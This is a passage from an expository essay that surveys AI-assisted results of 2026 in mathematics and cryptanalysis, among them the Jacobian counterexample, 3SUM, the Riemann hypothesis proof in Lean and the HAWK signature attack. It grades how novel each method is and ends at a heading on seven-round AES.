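Most of these tools were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had compared combinations in the same class for a different purpose. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown that there are "infinite class field towers", endless sequences of fields in which r stays bounded. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split as required. Other mathematicians had used such towers for error-correcting codes and for packing spheres. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the new proof. The Lean version takes only two earlier results as given, both about these towers.

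Letting the degree of the field grow was the new step for this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine, says it was easy to miss because the natural generalisation keeps one field and enlarges the region. Every field then gives the same bound that Erdős had found, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

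The model wrote the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The checkers simplified the argument further. Sawin, for example, saw that one splitting prime was enough, although the model had used many. The exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes that Sawin has since raised the exponent to 1.014. The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3.

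Most of the comments support classifying the method as transfer. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. He says it gives discrete geometry no powerful new geometric tool, although he expects it to have a major impact on the field. The method could reach level 3 if growing-degree constructions solve other problems in discrete geometry. Sawin considered two closely related questions, on the number of distinct distances and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

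### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of new ones, each calculated with a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant is a formula for how much the map stretches space around each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place and another polynomial map can undo it.

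In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample with three variables. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),

y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1+xy and 4+3xy both equal −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second formula gives 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

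Finding the map was much harder than checking it, for reasons Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The three polynomials have degree up to 7, so their determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each polynomial. Coefficients chosen at random would almost certainly not satisfy all the conditions, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

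Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear expression L by a quadratic expression Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three pairs produce the same cubic. Someone who knows the pair approximately can still recover it exactly from the cubic, because a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly and the root that came from L stays recognisable. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, which is the combination the conjecture ruled out.

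This works as long as L and Q have no root in common. Tao ensures this by setting their resultant, which is zero when they share a root, equal to 1. The pair has five coefficients, and fixing the resultant and one coefficient of the cubic reduces the five dimensions to three. For a suitable choice of that coefficient, the remaining space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so the multiplication can be written as three polynomials in three variables. Tao calls this equivalence a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

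Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a public model according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Ramos and colleagues report that his announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and credited the model with work that led to the map. Bartosz Naskręcki, who was waiting for a full account, told The Next Web that a one-line prompt would not have been enough.

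The map is an answer to one question, so its level depends on how Alpöge and Fable found it. The geometric explanation came afterwards and may be unrelated to the search. If Fable found the map by thinking of factoring cubics, this would be transfer, because resultants and roots are classical. If it mainly searched through a well-chosen family of maps, reuse would be a fairer level. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that experts consider the result a milestone, which is a judgement about its significance rather than its method.

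### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, computer scientists hypothesized that neither could be lowered, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard.

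Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had discovered. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The algorithm has no practical use yet. Even ignoring the enormous constant factors, the length of the list would have to be a 377-digit number before the new 3SUM exponent halved the work.

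The core of the algorithm multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry of the product is calculated by combining a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. Suppose these rows and columns have length D, the product has N² entries, and only N²/√D of them are wanted. Calculating the wanted entries separately takes about N²√D operations. Calculating the whole product takes at least N², since there are N² entries to write down. For small enough D, the new algorithm finds the wanted entries in about N²/D⁰·⁰⁶³ operations, fewer than either of these methods.

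*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) makes the saving easier to see. In its version, each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one private product that no other entry uses. The pool has 6ᵏ products and serves k × 6ᵏ⁻¹ entries. With k = 81, this is one shared product for every 13.5 entries. Computing the whole grid still requires a private product for each entry, but someone who wants only a few entries can skip most of the private products, and the shared pool is small. The algorithm applies the same step repeatedly to smaller blocks, which compounds the saving.

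Arnold Schönhage published the underlying identity in 1981, and Don Coppersmith used it in 1982 to build a fast method for multiplying long, thin matrices. The new idea was to follow only the branches of Coppersmith's calculation that lead to wanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this kind of pruning with other identities, without success. Pruning works with Schönhage's identity because so many entries share the same products.

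The rest came from reductions, which turn one problem into another. Researchers had mostly built them to show that if 3SUM or shortest paths was hard, other problems must be hard too. But a reduction also turns a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, so the improvement carried over to many other problems, including comparing RNA structures and packing a knapsack with the most valuable items.

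Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that the model was internal to Anthropic. The two authors say they worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend Claude's algorithm, derived further consequences, and made the presentation accessible. They left out much more complicated versions with slightly better exponents. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

Other specialists, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), soon reworked the method to solve 3SUM without matrices in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They call the original matrix step surprising, because algorithm designers usually treat matrix multiplication as a black box and have seldom gained by changing its internal steps. Their solution combines a new way of hashing numbers into sets with a calculation on sets that Andreas Björklund and others had restricted to selected outputs in 2010. They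 also improved the algorithms for finding k numbers with a given sum, for every odd k from 5 up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed larger values of k as an open question.

Of the five results, this is the strongest candidate for a new technique (level 3). The tool for selected entries does something no earlier known tool did, across a whole family of problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it a new technique. The argument for level 2 is that the identity, the recursion and most of the reductions were old, and that the 2010 paper had pruned a similar calculation. That precedent weakens the claim to novelty, but nobody had managed to use such pruning on these problems, so level 3 seems more likely.

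### Fourier transforms

The discrete Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, repeatedly splits the samples in half and takes about n log n operations.

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer than n log n steps for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. The mathematician David Harvey noted that many experts had believed n log n was optimal for multiplication. On 24 November OpenAI gave the full answer for the transform in the standard linear-circuit model, where each step adds fixed multiples of earlier values. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), about n√(log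 n) operations are enough, no circuit can use fewer, and Lean has checked the proof. For about a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the count falls to between a fifth and a quarter of n log n, ignoring constant factors.

The two halves of the November result are different kinds of achievement. A single good circuit is enough to show that n√(log n) operations suffice, but showing that no circuit can do better requires an argument that covers every possible circuit. The operation counts and the Lean proof don't show whether the ideas were borrowed or new, or how much people steered the work. The result can't be assigned a level until specialists have compared its method with earlier ones.

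### Does recombination count as invention?

Arul Shankar, a number theorist and one of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof, wrote that it shows current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author are more sceptical in their August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. They sort AI's advances in mathematics into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They think AI systems can recombine ideas in new ways, but that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach".

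The two positions are closer than these quotations suggest. Schneier and his co-author accept that choosing the right direction, or seeing an unexpected connection between subjects, is a form of creativity, but they had not seen a substantial new conceptual framework. Shankar doesn't say that the model built one. He praises it for fixing the primes and varying the field, which is familiar in some parts of number theory, and for using a tower of fields, which is much less common. Both accounts are compatible with transfer, and the disagreement is largely about whether transfer deserves to be called original.

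#### Schneier's two categories

The categories overlap because "counterexample" describes a result, while "new application of known techniques" describes how it was obtained. The unit distance result is a counterexample, but the essay reasonably lists it as a new application of known techniques. The Jacobian map is a counterexample regardless of the method that produced it. The eigenweights paper, which the essay doesn't discuss, fits well under new applications of known techniques.

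The October results are a harder test. According to the essay, the known techniques in the second category are ones that human experts "either did not know or did not think of using". This isn't true of 3SUM, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew the matrix techniques and tried pruning them, but failed. It is only partly true of unit distances, since Tsimerman had thought of using fields of growing degree. So broad knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' success. Bloom credits AI with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as vast knowledge of techniques, and in these two cases patience may have mattered more.

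The faster Fourier algorithms could count as counterexamples to the belief that n log n was optimal. The proof that no circuit beats n√(log n) is not a counterexample, because it is a general statement about all circuits. It might still fit the second category, applications of known techniques, but then that category would include almost any proof that doesn't introduce a new theory.

The essay's claim about frameworks has held up better. As far as experts have analysed these methods, none introduces concepts or standards that have reorganised a field the way Galois's groups did. François Charton, an engineer at the company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that building theories was "completely out of reach" for AI. These five results don't contradict him, though mathematicians are still studying later proofs, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis.

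#### Shankar's original ideas

Shankar had an unusual advantage in judging originality because he could read a record of the model's reasoning. The model spent most of that reasoning looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. It quickly tried a wide range of ideas, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. An ingenious mathematician could work this way, but so could a system that tries many things until one works, and it is hard to tell which is which from a successful attempt alone.

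The 3SUM algorithm is stronger evidence for his view because two leading specialists had looked in nearly the same place and missed it. The eigenweights paper is weaker evidence because its method, though elegant and new to the people who had posed the problem, was already standard in a neighboring field. The Jacobian map looks ingenious, but nobody can tell whether an ingenious idea produced it until someone documents the search.

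Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, is more cautious, partly because the failed attempts are missing from the record. She also believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier and worked on it for as long as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to bring them together.

#### The reply that people also recombine

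A common reply to sceptics is that most human mathematics is transfer too, and there is good evidence for this. Erdős's 1947 proof is one example, and Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, points out that people have settled other well-known problems, such as the finite field Kakeya conjecture, with fairly short and clever arguments. If the unit distance proof did not count as invention because it relied on recombination, much of the work in good journals would not count either.

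The reply is less effective against the claim that people can still do things AI can't, because that claim calls for a comparison with the best human work, not typical work. To make this comparison, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because the experts could instead have tried all 2ᵏ possible lists.

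For the unit distance proof, Gowers's list of hints starts with looking for a counterexample and generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested the next hint, to use fields of growing degree but keep the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. He guesses that the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances would be quite a bit longer, because they brought several surprising ideas into the subject. By this measure, the human proof would be ahead, although Gowers calls his estimates wild speculation.

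By the same measure, the 3SUM result complicates both sides' views. Alman and Vassilevska Williams already had the hint about pruning, and perhaps the main thing they lacked was the advice to use Schönhage's identity. Such a short list of hints supports the view that AI is finding proofs of low complexity. But specialists had missed this proof for decades, so a short list doesn't mean that a proof was easy to find.

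Recombination therefore counts as invention when the combination becomes a tool that solves problems earlier tools could not. The 3SUM method already meets most of this standard. The unit distance method could meet it later, but there is little sign that the eigenweights calculation will.

The table uses Feng and colleagues' scale for autonomy and significance. A means essentially autonomous and C means collaboration, while significance runs from 0 to 4. The unit distance result gets a 3 because Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The autonomy and significance grades are this reference's own, except for the eigenweights paper's A and 2. A question mark means the placement is uncertain.

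| Result | Level | Autonomy | Significance | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | 2 | A | 2 | A combinatorialist might call the method reuse |
| Unit distance conjecture | 2 | A | 3 | Level 3 if the construction solves other problems |
| Jacobian conjecture | 2? | C? | 3? | How Alpöge and Fable found the map |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 3? | A | 3? | Earlier work had pruned a similar calculation |
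| Fourier transform | ? | ? | 3? | Where the ideas came from and how much people steered |

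## Proofs checked by computer but not yet understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The people who maintain Lean certified the proof within a day. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Although the theorem is certain, the level of its method will remain unknown until someone understands how the proof works.

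### The theorem in plain words

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to a given number. Up to a million, it predicts about 78,628 primes, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

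The Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the "critical line", where the real part is 1/2. A zero off this line would mean larger errors in estimates of how many primes there are up to a given number. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis, and all of these are now theorems. Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are used in the same way to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

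### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge says that he chose the problem and set the direction, and that Claude did much of the work that completed the proof. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The method relies on polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as (x−2)³ does at 2. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge says he recognised in an argument from OpenAI a version of the method that did not use multiplicity.

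Alpöge then steered the work towards a similar setting for the primes. There he and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts". Each lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. He credits Claude with suggesting a chain length of about √x lifts for a sum over the primes up to x. He says this was one of dozens of such moments, and that he has little mastery of the automorphic forms the argument needs.

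On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is a collaboration (C), since both sides contributed something essential. It is an unusual one because the human contributor can't fully judge the AI's share of the mathematics.

### What the checks establish

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that Alpöge's proof meets all of them:

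1. The formal statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

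The first criterion needs careful checking. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg found a weakness in an early version of the statement. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there. If that arbitrary value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

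Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested the meaning of the theorem in another way. He combined the proof with existing Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention zeros. The inequality sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. If the definition of the zeta function were wrong, he would probably not have been able to derive such an elementary statement.

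Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers had to go through 1,484,729 definitions and results to confirm it.

Formalising a proof can show exactly where an argument is incomplete. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and a reviewer advised him to put it into Lean. Doing so forced him to state a claim that his manuscript had used without proving. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but it needed them never to take square values, which doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. However, when an argument is complete, Lean accepts it without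 indicating which steps mattered.

### What is known about the proof's ideas

Readable accounts appeared quickly. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with AI help, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements without proving them. Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a full argument of about 700 pages, drafted with help from OpenAI and Anthropic models. It relies only on results in the literature and does not refer to the Lean code.

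Liu's outline explains why the length of the chain matters. Let R measure, after rescaling and small corrections, how far a weighted count of primes up to x exceeds its expected value. A zero off the critical line would make R too large for some x, so it is enough to limit R from above. The proof does this in three steps:

1. Build a large family of automorphic forms and estimate the volume they span from above. With a chain of m theta lifts, the upper estimate falls by m × R in each dimension.
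2. Estimate the same volume from below. This uses a more advanced version of the fact that a whole number other than zero can't be closer to zero than 1.
3. Compare the two estimates. Liu's inequality involves two dimensions that are almost equal. If they are treated as equal, it becomes

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I.

A is the main part of the volume, and L and I are error terms. A cancels, which leaves

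mR ≤ 4L + 2I.

The chain has at least √x lifts, so dividing by m reduces the bound on R by that factor. The error terms multiply the bound by at most an arbitrarily small power of x, and the result is tight enough to exclude every zero off the line.

Most of the tools in this outline, including theta lifts and Galois representations, were already standard. The best candidate for a new technique (level 3) is using a long chain of lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. Liu reports that on 29 November he and the company AxiomMath independently released preprints that use the same strategy for a wider class of zeta functions. This is some evidence that the technique can be reused, but it is weaker than success on an unrelated problem would be, because the new cases are closely related to the original.

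#### New mathematics or a new connection

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that in March, Terence Tao suggested that proving something like the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. It also reports that in October, Tao thought the problem was still beyond AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof arrived about five weeks after his October remarks.

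Of Tao's two possibilities, a new type of mathematics would be level 3 or 4, and a new connection would be transfer (level 2). Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Liu's reliance on published results is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a new technique can be built entirely from old theorems. Nobody can yet say with confidence which one the proof contains.

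Zador, who is not a mathematician, also used AI to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This fits the idea that the proof made a new connection. However, the map sorts files by their names and the names of the results in them, so it shows how broad the proof is but not whether anyone had linked the same fields before.

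A second, independent proof would be a useful comparison, because ideas common to both might be ones the problem requires. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced a draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), doubts that the draft will hold up, but stresses that he has never met Masullo and could be wrong. He gives little weight to the AI analyses people sent him claiming to find serious errors, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to things that are easy to fix. Until specialists settle whether the draft works, it can't help with grading Alpöge's proof.

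### Why length settles nothing

Before Liu's version, Claude had drafted a written account of more than 250,000 pages for Alpöge, who decided not to publish it. According to Maier, Thomas Bloom found this length more surprising than the claim itself. The length does not imply either that the proof contains something profound or that it is brute force.

Some of the length was padding. Alpöge found that Theorem 1 of the long draft stated that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original's length. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it omits the proof of a central arithmetic estimate.

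| Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Yes |
| Claude's written draft | Over 250,000 pages | Unpublished |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | No, 13 statements left unproved |
| Sernau's Lean proof | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Liu's written proof | About 700 pages | Yes, according to Liu |
| Holtz's derivation | Short | No, one central estimate left unproved |

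Readers can't judge the level of even the shorter versions by their length. In September 2026 Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took more than 13 million lines, though mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem since the 1990s. But a new idea may take a single line, as the suggestion to use √x lifts does. A 700-page proof could be one such idea plus the routine work to make it rigorous, or hundreds of known arguments that nobody had thought to combine. To tell which, a reader has to find the steps that an expert could not have filled in, then look for earlier uses of them.

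### The earlier result on zeros

Three months before the full proof, an unreleased Claude model had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and proved a weaker result. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to try the hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did so, and Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version.

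Anthropic presented the work as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas, which suggests reuse or transfer. Other mathematicians could understand it quickly. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of the two-thirds result, from September, and Knausgård's improvement to 67.35%, from October.

Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* made the stronger claim that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Both may have been right about those techniques, since Alpöge traces the November proof to Stepanov's method and dates the first step to 6 October. But the limits of those techniques were a poor guide to how soon an AI system would find another method.

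### Navier–Stokes and the exotic spheres

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it can. In the proof, an outside force, which the institute's wording of the problem allows, pushes the fluid, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The proof has been checked by computer in Lean, so the breakdown itself is not in doubt.

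It is less clear how much of the proof came from AI. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* a heated dispute over how much AI and human mathematicians each contributed. The dispute affects the grade for autonomy and the question of who deserves credit for any new technique. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own solution in November. To assign a level to either solution, specialists would need to compare the way it makes the flow break down with earlier attempts, and establish who came up with the design.

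The exotic spheres are even newer. An exotic sphere is a shape that can be stretched continuously into an ordinary sphere, but not if the stretching must also be smooth, with no creases. John Milnor found the first examples in 1956, in seven dimensions, but nobody knew whether any existed in four. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that none did.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The papers construct exotic four-dimensional spheres, and Lean has checked the main result. Topologists had long had candidates for such spheres but no way to show that any of them differed from the ordinary one. If the model found a new quantity that distinguishes them, its method would be a strong candidate for level 3. If it found a better candidate sphere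 and used a known quantity, the method would probably be transfer. By 5 December, experts had had the papers for one day, far too little time to determine which it did.

### Do theorems matter without understanding?

Months before these proofs, the mathematician David Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that solving famous problems misses the point of mathematics. He uses one of his own theorems as an example. Once he had thought of it, he knew it was true and that proving it would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of that kind should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of the new definitions to settle a classical problem, and the definitions also appear in a 700-page book by others.

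Bessis complains that mathematicians give credit and jobs for proving the hardest theorems, and none for coming up with definitions. AI could therefore wreck the profession's system of rewards while barely affecting what he considers its real work. On the working scale, that work is closest to new frameworks (level 4). If he is right, we can learn little about the most valuable kind of invention by counting solved problems, however famous they are.

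In a related argument, De Toffoli and Duede say that a proof should contain ideas people can grasp and share, so that a reader has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. Lean partly meets this demand because anyone can rerun the check, but rerunning it gives the reader confidence in the result without showing why it is true.

Calegari replies to this view in a post on Persiflage, though he was not addressing Bessis. He agrees that understanding is the goal. But Brian Conrad, another number theorist, had told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one didn't fully understand, and Calegari asked in response whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He compared the proof to a book that Alpöge had found in a vast library and that everyone could now try to read, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He later regretted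 that his wording of the comparison made Alpöge sound passive.

The reply convincingly defends releasing the proof, but it doesn't fully answer Bessis, because it depends on people learning something from the book. They have at least started. Three mathematicians have proposed a collaborative project to produce a human-readable proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

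Fukui calls the work still to be done an "understanding debt" and argues that people must do this work because methods spread only through minds. The preprints of 29 November complicate that claim. They extended the strategy nine days after its release, before most mathematicians had absorbed it, and Liu used AI to help with the reasoning in his account of the original proof. An AI system may therefore be able to apply a method to a closely related problem while most experts are still learning how it works. Applying it to a distant problem is harder because a person or system must first identify what the two problems have in common.

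## Attacks on cryptographic designs

Cryptography is a good field for testing whether AI systems can find new methods. Designers publish every detail of a cipher or signature scheme and invite others to break it, so a design that has stood for years has usually resisted the techniques that specialists know. The literature records how much computation the best attack so far requires, so new attacks can be compared with it. Anyone can also confirm some attacks by running the code and checking whether it recovers the secret key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One runs in a few hours, but the other requires far too much computation for anyone to run.

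### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to a third round of expert review in May 2026, after two rounds over two years. It was fast, had short signatures and needed only whole-number arithmetic, but nobody had deployed it yet.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. The scheme disguises a simple lattice, and an attacker has to work out how. The computation required grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent.

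In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that someone who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice could halve the dimension in this way. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said their work did not affect HAWK at the time. No such symmetry was known until Mythos Preview found one.

Anthropic tested the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target. It reduced the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million, and a 96-core server can now recover one in under four hours. The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for real use. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that recovering a key would take 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, down from 2²⁸⁸.

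Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several agents worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices. The operator's advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

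The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Doubling the parameters would have restored security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete. Two October papers, *Beyond LWE* (2026) and *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), treat the result as established. *Beyond LWE* adds that the attack exploits HAWK's particular algebraic structure and does not solve the general problem of recognising a disguised lattice.

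#### How close people were

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* quotes two people who knew the problem well. Van Gent thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He thinks the last step is often easier than the earlier ones, because "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place".

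According to the article, a human reached similar results later that week. This probably refers to *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), a preprint posted on 30 July. Their method is different and reduces the dimension by less. For HAWK-512, an earlier analysis by Ducas required solving lattice problems in dimension 513. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Anthropic's attack reduced it to 257.

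Another group, Cong Ling and his colleagues, had proposed an attack in June that would have broken HAWK completely if four unproven assumptions held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the attack with help from Claude and GPT models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days. A quantity linked to the number of attempts the attack needs rose about 360-fold when the dimension doubled from 8 to 16, which was much too fast for the claim to hold. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling wrote on NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

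Mythos Preview was the first to find this attack on HAWK, but several groups were close and people had already laid out the approach. The result is best graded as transfer (level 2) because the model had to supply the missing piece, though one could argue for reuse because van Gent and Pulles had made their method for HAWK. Straznickas and Weis explain that the earlier attacks they know of all relied on the same symmetry of HAWK's number system, while the new attack relies on another. It also uses an algorithm by Ducas on a kind of lattice that his original proof does not cover. The construction could reach level 3 if it helped to break other schemes, but it does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

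Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for feedback on which parts of the attack came from earlier work, and say that AI-assisted work makes proper attribution harder. Saarinen notes that the team already knew most of the ingredients well. A grader without access to the designers might have given the model too much credit. The same could have happened with the uncited proofs in First Proof.

### Seven-round AES

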